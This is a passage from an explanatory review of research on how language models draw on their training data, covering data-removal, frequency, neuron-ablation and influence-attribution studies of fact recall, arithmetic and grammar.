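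Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues instead replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest for each question. The table gives accuracy on questions the original model had just learned.

| Model and benchmark | Retrained on the original text | Retrained without BM25's choices | Guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
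| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

Removing the supporting documents eliminated 22% to 66% of the model's advantage over guessing. But the first column shows that the model also lost 10% to 22% of the questions when it was retrained on exactly the same text. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to small random differences in how the computation runs across many processors. Yu and colleagues' retrained models were similarly unstable when only the seed changed, so a few lost answers are weak evidence about any particular document.

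Removing facts from an entire stage of training gives a stricter test. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. To test whether the model could answer in Persian using facts that appeared only in its English training data, they chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and removed them from the Persian text in several ways. The model had to pick the right answer from five plausible options.

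| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English only) | – | 26.0% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those that name the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without random sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.79% | 47.2% |

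Training on the complete Persian text improved accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing the sentences that named both subject and answer eliminated only about a third of that gain, while removing every sentence that named the subject eliminated about two thirds. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model had learned many of the facts from passages that named the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text didn't lower accuracy, so the loss wasn't caused by having less training text.

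Some knowledge did carry over from English. After the researchers removed every mention of the subjects, the model answered correctly in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. The model trained only on English scored 27.5% and 24.1%. Transfer was best for subjects that the English text mentioned often. Accuracy was close to the English-only model's for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, but reached 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million.

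Even so, most of the facts the model could recall in English were unavailable in Persian. Its recall depended heavily on the language of the training text that contained the fact, which is more like retrieving stored text than using a general understanding of the world. Larger models may share more between languages, and English and Persian are a difficult pair because they use different scripts.

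Guessing also accounts for some of the correct answers. After every mention was removed, accuracy was 32.4% when the wrong options were plausible and 42.4% when they were chosen at random. A Persian name suggests an Iranian birthplace, which is often enough to rule out the other options. So a correct answer after removal may be a guess rather than the result of recalling the fact or applying a reliable rule, like the guess of Addis Ababa in Chang and colleagues' study.

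Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further by replacing the names of people, places and other entities throughout the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. They also trained matching models on the original text. Without a passage to read, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens scored 33.8% on a test of facts if the text had real names and 3.7% if it had placeholders. With a passage containing the answer, the model trained on real names scored 38.9% and the one trained on placeholders scored 45.6%.

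The first comparison exaggerates the loss because the test questions also contained placeholders, which made questions such as where PERSON184 was born impossible to answer. The second comparison is more informative. The models learned to find an answer in a passage at least as well without the names, so this ability evidently doesn't depend on remembering facts about particular people and places.

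### Arithmetic

Sums allow a cleaner test than facts, because researchers can remove some number pairs and keep others that require the same method. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on five tasks:

- adding two numbers from 0 to 99;
- adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113;
- adding two numbers written in base 9;
- calculating a + 2b + 3;
- working out how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm from the number of legs and heads.

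The models were first trained on a random 70% of the data and tested on the rest. They answered every test question correctly, which is the usual evidence that a model has learned to add.

They then held out a block of neighbouring questions. From a grid of all 10,000 addition questions, with the first number along one side and the second along the other, they removed a square centred on 50 + 50 with sides of 20. This held out 441 questions and left more than 95% for training, so the models had more examples than before. Every number still appeared in training, but the numbers from 40 to 60 were never added to each other.

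GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, still answered questions near the edges of the removed square correctly, but it failed in the middle, where it had no similar sums to learn from. This pattern fits case-based reasoning, in which the model relies on similar sums. A model that had learned to add should do as well in the middle as at the edges, and one that could only repeat sums it had seen should fail everywhere in the square.

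The effect of the square's size supports this interpretation. When its sides were 10 long, every question in it was close to some training example, and GPT-2 got them all right. Accuracy fell as the square grew. Holes also appeared when the researchers moved the square, and when they extended the range of numbers to 200 or 500 and enlarged the square in proportion. GPT-2-medium, with 355 million parameters, did better than GPT-2 on the larger squares but still failed on many questions, and Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also had holes.

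They also tried the conditions that produce "grokking", in which a small network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training set. Accuracy on the held-out questions improved late in training but remained far below accuracy on the training set.

The pattern changed when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add digit by digit in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. For squares with sides of 20 or more, accuracy rose considerably, and the holes became triangles. The model could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. In 47 + 48, the units add up to 15, so the model has to carry 1 and calculate 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. That step occurs only when both numbers are in the forties, and the removed square contained all of those pairs. The model could do 4 + 4 without a carry because it had seen the same step in the units column of many other sums.

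Hu and colleagues conclude that the scratchpad didn't teach the model to use rules, because the model only recited steps it had seen. That seems too harsh, because their own definition of rule-based reasoning allows a limited set of memorised steps. Digit-by-digit addition needs at most 200 steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. The model had apparently learned how to combine these steps and lacked only the ones the researchers had removed. However, the model couldn't work out 4 + 4 + 1 without having seen that step, whereas a person who knows that 4 + 4 is 8 can add 1 without having practised it.

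In a further experiment, researchers gave models a short program for addition in the prompt and trained them to quote each line as they carried it out. After this training on sums of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after scratchpad training. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples to exceed 95% on 12-digit sums. Most of the remaining mistakes came from carrying out a line incorrectly, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

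This shows that a model can learn to follow a rule given in its prompt. It doesn't show that training on sums alone would put the rule into the model's weights. The main tests also used longer numbers, not a held-out square. GPT-3.5 needed far fewer examples than Llama-2-7B, so part of the ability to follow rules probably came from pretraining.

This hole in accuracy doesn't appear in every model. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) added sine and cosine functions to a transformer's attention layers, which makes repeating patterns easier to represent. They pretrained a 1.1-billion-parameter version and compared it with OLMo-1B, a standard transformer of the same size, on finding remainders after division by 113 and on computing a + 2b + 3. Both models had near-perfect accuracy on the training questions. In the middle of the square of questions left out of training, OLMo-1B's accuracy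 fell almost to zero, while the new model had no obvious hole in either task. The same fine-tuning examples can therefore lead one model to rely on similar cases and another to learn something closer to the rule.

### Grammar

A speaker of English can say "a beautiful five days" without having heard that phrase before. The phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every example of such phrases they could find from a language model's training text, then tested whether the model could accept them.

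They trained small transformers on a collection of 100 million words, about as much language as a child might encounter. The construction appeared 2,448 times in 11.5 million utterances. For each test phrase, the model had to score the correct version above four faulty ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days", so random guessing would succeed only 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the complete text succeeded about 70% of the time, and models trained with the construction removed still succeeded 47% of the time.

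Misra and Mahowald considered that their filter might have missed some examples. They replaced the construction in the training data with a version in the wrong order, such as "five beautiful a days", and tested whether models learned that instead. After training on thousands of these faulty phrases, models preferred them in only 37% of tests, but got 43% right on the real construction, which the filter had removed. A few missed examples are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

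The models seem to have learned the pattern from more common phrases such as "A few days is all we need", which also treats several days as a single quantity. When the researchers removed phrases like this as well, unseen examples of the construction became 36.5% less likely on average, while removing the same amount of other text had much less effect. Models that had seen the construction generalised better from examples with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns than from examples that repeated the same few.

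Patil and colleagues applied the same method to 15 areas of grammar, including subject-verb agreement. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing the examples generally lowered accuracy only slightly, both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network. It concludes that memorisation alone can't explain the models' success. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) similarly found no consistent effect from removing direct examples of constructions that some linguists think children couldn't learn without innate knowledge.

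*A Unified Assessment* warns that examples of complex questions are themselves complex sentences, so removing them leaves a simpler corpus that may be easier to learn from. This could hide some of the damage from losing the examples.

The evidence is mixed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Oba and colleagues that found only weak generalisation, and three other studies in which models failed to generalise to particular constructions. Misra and Mahowald's models also lost about a third of their accuracy. Models therefore retain grammar to varying degrees after removal, perhaps depending on how much related text is left.

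Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find this related text. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked every sentence by its influence on each of Patil and colleagues' 15 areas of grammar. They then set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and retrained from the same starting weights with the sentences in the same order.

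Removing the supporting documents lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, in all 15 areas and for all five models tested. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that BM25 chose for their shared words had a smaller effect. So did removing 60,000 direct examples in the five areas with enough of them to compare, although many other direct examples remained.

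This is useful support for influence rankings because the researchers confirmed them by retraining. It also shows what diffuse influence can look like when a model has learned a general pattern. Direct examples made up at most 34% of the top 60,000 sentences for any area of grammar, and less than 19% for all but one. Removing the sentences chosen for an area lowered accuracy in that area by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for other areas. In closely related areas, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points.

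A learned rule therefore still depends on the training data. It can survive when researchers remove direct examples, because other sentences support it, but it can weaken when they remove those other sentences instead. Some of the largest losses were in areas that the models had barely learned to begin with, so the damage to a well-learned rule may be smaller.

### Does the hole in arithmetic contradict reasoning from procedures?

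Hu and colleagues found that models answer sums by drawing on similar cases, while Ruis and colleagues concluded that models use procedures learned from many documents. Both studied arithmetic with small numbers, but under very different conditions.

Hu and colleagues' models trained up to 100 times on roughly 10,000 bare questions and answers. These examples included no explanation of how to add, and a model could get every training question right by estimating from neighbouring sums. Web text contains worked solutions, explanations and code, which make a model more likely to learn a method. The models had presumably also encountered sums like 50 + 50 in pretraining, yet they failed on them after fine-tuning. The repeated training may have replaced a better method that the larger models already had.

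There is some evidence that language models had a general method for addition. GPT-3.5 got 46% of 15-digit sums right when it had to answer directly. There are about 8 × 10²⁹ pairs of 15-digit numbers, so it can't have seen close neighbours of more than a tiny fraction of them. It may still have combined stored results for shorter groups of digits.

The two findings are also compatible if a model learns the order of the steps as a procedure and fills in the digits from stored or similar cases. GPT-2 did something like this with a scratchpad when it set out 47 + 48 correctly but failed on the one step it hadn't seen. Ruis and colleagues' evidence is strongest for how models set out a slope calculation and weakest for how they get the individual digits. On this view, the same documents could influence their models' answers to all slope questions, even if the models still rely on similar cases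 for 62 − 19.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could remove from the pretraining data every subtraction in which both numbers are between 40 and 60, whether it appears in digits, words, code or a table, and pretrain a model on the rest. They would then ask the model for the slope of the line through (3, 47) and (4, 58), which requires 58 − 47, and the line through (3, 27) and (4, 38), which requires 38 − 27. The answer is 11 in both cases, but only the first depends on a subtraction that was removed from the training data.

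If the model does equally well on both kinds of question, it has learned to subtract. If it sets out the formula correctly but gets the digits wrong throughout the square, it was recalling individual results. If it fails only in the middle of the square, it was relying on similar cases, as GPT-2 did. A separate run that removes the documents explaining slopes should leave the model able to subtract but less able to find a slope. Each run would need to be repeated with several seeds and compared with one that removes random documents.

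The hardest part would be finding every subtraction, since even a shop's page offering 11 off a price of 58 contains one. Researchers could avoid this by inventing an operation, such as ⊕, and adding thousands of worked examples to the pretraining text, leaving out a square of number pairs. They would then know every document the model could have learned the operation from. They could also rank the documents by their influence on the model's answers to questions inside and outside the square. If the model answered both correctly and the same examples ranked highly for both, shared influence would have correctly identified a learned rule. If the rankings were just as similar but the model failed inside the square, the similarity would have reflected something else, such as the layout of the answers.

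## Do word counts and the model's internal workings tell the same story?

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, but two other kinds of evidence take less and also avoid influence scores. Researchers can count how often the training text mentions what a question asks about. They can also disable parts of the trained model and see which questions it can no longer answer correctly.

If a model subtracts by a general rule, it should do as well with rare numbers as with common ones, and the parts of the network that subtract should work for any pair of numbers. If it recalls each result, its accuracy should depend on how often the training text contains that result.

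### Accuracy and word counts

For each test question, researchers count the training documents that contain both the answer and a term from the question, such as "29,029" and "Everest". They then group the questions by this count and calculate the model's accuracy in each group.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites two early findings about frequency. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) linked models' arithmetic performance to how often terms occur in the pretraining text. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models struggle with facts about rarely mentioned subjects.

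The finding about facts fits the earlier point that influence can be diffuse when a model recalls a common fact. The arithmetic finding suggests that the models hadn't fully learned the rules of arithmetic.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compared the counts with the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy. The study used the Pythia models and the Pile, the public corpus of about 207 billion tokens they were trained on.

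1. Take short phrases from each question and its correct answer, and keep the pairs with similar meanings. In a translation task, a pair might be a phrase and its translation.
2. Count how often both phrases occur in the same document, and divide by how often the first phrase occurs. If the first phrase occurs 1,000 times and the pair 50 times, the count-based probability of the second phrase is 5%.
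3. Find the probability that the language model gives to the second phrase when it appears in the correct answer.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two probabilities over all the pairs.

Wang and colleagues call this correlation "distributional memorization". It was highest for the trivia questions in TriviaQA, where it exceeded 0.35 in the strongest setting and grew with model size. In MMLU, it exceeded 0.25 for knowledge questions when they used three-word phrases, and was lower for reasoning questions. They found no significant correlation for translation or for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

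This weakly supports the contrast Ruis and colleagues drew between facts and reasoning. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of this correlation, so a model that merely guesses would also appear to generalise. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the lack of correlation there is poor evidence of reasoning. The gap between MMLU's knowledge and reasoning questions also largely disappeared with five-word phrases.

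Models with more than 410 million parameters performed better on all four tasks when the counts were higher. Wang and colleagues point out that more relevant text could also help a model to generalise, so the improvement needn't come from recall. A corpus with more worked examples of slope problems should produce a model that is better at solving them, whether it stores the examples or learns the method.

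They also directly estimated the influence of 50 documents per test question, by comparing gradients at several snapshots from training. Documents had the most influence on TriviaQA answers, less on MMLU and least on translation. This agrees with the lower influence per nat that Ruis and colleagues found for reasoning. But these estimates measure how much influence each document had, and 50 documents chosen for their matching phrases can't show how influence is spread over a corpus.

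In a final experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for each task to be either more or less similar to the pretraining text. Closer wording raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 0.3 to 19 percentage points in the five models they tested. On GSM8K, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points. They report just one prompt of each kind per task, so other differences in wording may explain some of these changes.

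Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on reasoning tasks because they generalise more, but this may not hold everywhere. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four tiny models on single-digit sums, and only the smallest could add and subtract 5 and 7 when those pairs were held out of training.

### A shortcut learned from millions of mentions

A model can also learn a wrong rule from a great many documents, instead of storing the answer or learning the right rule. Chan and colleagues studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The correct method is to compare the two areas, but a model could instead choose the country it has seen mentioned more often, or always choose the one in a particular position in the question.

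The researchers fitted a simple statistical model at each of many snapshots during training to predict the language model's choices from three features: which country the training text had mentioned more often so far, which came first in the question, and which is actually larger. They measured each feature's importance by how much worse the predictions became without it.

In models with 163 million parameters, frequency mattered most at first, then position, and finally the true areas. The models reached the last phase only when area comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training text. At 1%, they skipped the position phase. OLMo-2 models trained on natural text went through the phases in the same order, but the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas.

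Choosing the more familiar country is a reasonable guess when the question asks for the larger one, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales). But the 32-billion-parameter model also chose the more familiar option when that choice was usually wrong. At the first public snapshot, frequency was the most important feature in 8 of the 9 tasks that asked for the smaller or earlier item.

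Chan and colleagues didn't rank documents by influence. The OLMo-2 corpus mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. If a model prefers China because of this difference, no single mention can matter much, and a ranking would probably show extremely diffuse influence on its answer. That diffuse influence would not be evidence that the model uses a rule for comparing areas.

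The position habit is a problem for the stronger test, which checks whether questions share influential documents. After training on 84 billion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model was asked which of two people was born more recently. For 72.5% of pairs, it chose whoever was named second, even after the researchers swapped the names. It was right in both orders for only 19.5%. Text that strengthened this habit would presumably influence its answers about almost any two people. Shared influence would then correctly suggest that the model was applying a rule, but it wouldn't show that the rule was a bad one.

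The later phase looks more like a real comparison. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues left 4,644 pairs of countries, a fifth of the total, out of the synthetic examples. The true areas became about as important for these pairs as for the others, so the model wasn't just recalling each comparison. It may still not have known the areas, because a rough ranking would be enough. A country that was larger in most of its training examples is likely to be larger in a new pair.

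Chan and colleagues also tested what causes the frequency phase by choosing training text that mentioned all countries about equally often. The phase became much weaker, and the model learned the correct comparison sooner. They caution that choosing text this way changes its topics too.

### Which neurons produce the answer to a sum?

Nikankin and colleagues, who found the "bag of heuristics" described earlier, located the parts of a model that do arithmetic. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's output with its output for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the correct answer much less likely, they took the component to matter for arithmetic.

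In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the sum, and the later MLP layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for most of the model's performance. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, such as the first number being even or the result falling in a certain range.

Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular sum reduced accuracy almost to zero. This was true at every stage of training examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method. They built up gradually, as we would expect if very many documents each contributed a little.

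Given these results, diffuse influence doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned a general rule. A model can learn arithmetic from a great deal of text and still have only a collection of narrow tricks that sometimes fail. However, the researchers chose which patterns to look for and may have missed a more general one. They also studied models that read several digits as one token, and a model that reads each digit separately might do arithmetic differently.

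The numbers in a slope question hardly affected its influence scores, and Ruis and colleagues suggested this was because the attention layers determine the numbers. But if their models worked like Llama3-8B, the MLP layers, which the method covered, calculated the digits. The numbers' small effect would then need another explanation, such as the small gradients of digits the model predicts with near certainty.

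### Removing the flattest directions

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used the curvature of the loss to separate memorised text from more general abilities inside the model. Influence functions also rely on this curvature.

When a model has memorised a passage, small changes to certain weights make it much worse at predicting that passage, so the curvature for that passage is high. But different passages depend on different directions in weight space. Suppose 1,000 passages each have a curvature of 100 along their own direction and zero along the others. The average curvature along each direction is only 0.1. If all the passages also share a direction where each has a curvature of 1, the average there is 1. Directions that matter for only one passage therefore look flat when researchers average over many.

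Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B with K-FAC. They then edited two of the MLP weight matrices in three of its later layers, keeping the directions that held 60% of the total curvature and removing the flatter ones. They compared the edited model's accuracy with the original's.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
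| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also did some general damage, worsening the model's predictions of ordinary text by about 0.18 nats per token. Arithmetic may be especially sensitive to such damage because every digit must be right.

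Still, arithmetic declined even more than factual recall did, while logical reasoning was almost unaffected. This is hard to reconcile with a simple division between facts that a model retrieves and reasoning that it does by rule. One school problem asked for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, including 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

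That fits the possibility that Ruis and colleagues' rankings mainly reflect how models set out a calculation. But it doesn't prove that models store the results of sums. Merullo and colleagues say arithmetic may instead need precise calculations that use narrow, specialised directions. The neurons Nikankin and colleagues found could be an example, but neither team tested this.

After the edit, the model's accuracy in naming a company's chief executive, among the rarest types of fact tested, fell by 78%, while its accuracy in naming a country's largest city, one of the most common, barely changed. The ordering by frequency is approximate, but the pattern suggests that well-known facts depend on directions that the model also uses for much other text. A common fact can therefore have diffuse influence and survive an edit designed to remove memorisation, even though the model must have learned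 it from text that states it.

The results also support the earlier concern that heavy damping can hide the documents behind a rare fact, because both recited text and rare facts seem to depend on flat directions.

### What the model computes and what taught it

Disabling a neuron can show whether a model uses it to subtract, but doesn't identify the documents that led the model to learn this. Influence rankings estimate which documents changed the probability of an answer, without showing how the model computes that answer. The same data can also lead to different mechanisms, as in the arithmetic experiments of Dong and colleagues, and different data could lead to the same one. For example, two models could learn the same slope formula, one from textbooks and the other from code.

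To connect the two, researchers can rank documents by their influence on one part of the model instead of on an answer. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* for induction heads, which copy repeated patterns. In the influence formula, they replaced the log-probability of the completion with a measure of how strongly a head promotes the correct copy, and they used gradients and curvature only for that head's weights. The test sequences were random tokens repeated several times, so the head couldn't succeed by recalling a document.

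They studied Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters during the part of training when induction heads form, and scored all the training text from that period. This should detect the formation of such circuits, which Grosse and colleagues expected their own method to miss.

The top 10% of training samples accounted for up to half of the positive influence. When Chen and colleagues retrained the models without the most influential samples, the heads formed later or more weakly, while removing the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Repeating the influential samples made the heads form sooner. But the heads eventually became about equally strong in all cases, and they still developed when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in that period. The top samples apparently sped up the learning, but the model could learn copying from almost any text.

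This is good evidence that a model learns a general procedure from many interchangeable documents. Also as expected, the samples that influenced one induction head mostly influenced the others too, and had much less effect on heads that do something else.

However, the most influential samples included repetitive XML, LaTeX, database rows and a string that repeated "Aczg", rather than explanations of how to copy. When Chen and colleagues generated artificial text with similar patterns and added it to the training data, induction heads became 10% to 16% stronger in all four sizes of model. This suggests that the high ranking of such text wasn't an error, though a researcher looking for procedural knowledge could easily dismiss it as one.

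Their retraining experiments covered only small models and simple attention heads. They also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but there they inspected only the top samples.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced memorised text in a similar way. At each snapshot, they divided the change in a passage's loss among training examples and model layers. They compared passages that the Pythia models could reproduce after training on them more than five times with passages that the models could reproduce after training on them five times or fewer.

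Training on other text tended to make the model forget the frequently repeated passages, so it needed the repetition to keep reciting them. Such training interfered little with the rarer passages. The model recalled both kinds word for word, but the influence on a rare passage could come from a handful of documents, while the influence on a common one would be spread over many copies. This is direct evidence that recall has no single pattern of influence.

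The experiment used only 32 passages of each kind per model and simulated training steps instead of using the original ones. Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorisation, whereas Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by editing later layers of a different model. The two methods have not yet given consistent results about where memorised text is stored.

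A study of reasoning could combine these approaches. Researchers would find the neurons that produce the 43 in "62 − 19 = 43" and, separately, the components that write out the slope formula, then rank documents by their influence on each. If the model recalls the result, documents containing 62 − 19 should rank highest for the neurons that produce the 43. If it uses heuristics, the top documents for those neurons should contain other subtractions with results near 43. If it has learned a general method, subtractions of all kinds should influence them about equally.

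Researchers would then need to retrain without the top documents, to check that the neurons weaken and the model can no longer give the answers that depend on them. The Pythia and OLMo-2 models have the public data and snapshots this requires. But the largest model that Chen and colleagues retrained had 160 million parameters, and a model that small probably can't subtract two-digit numbers reliably enough to study.
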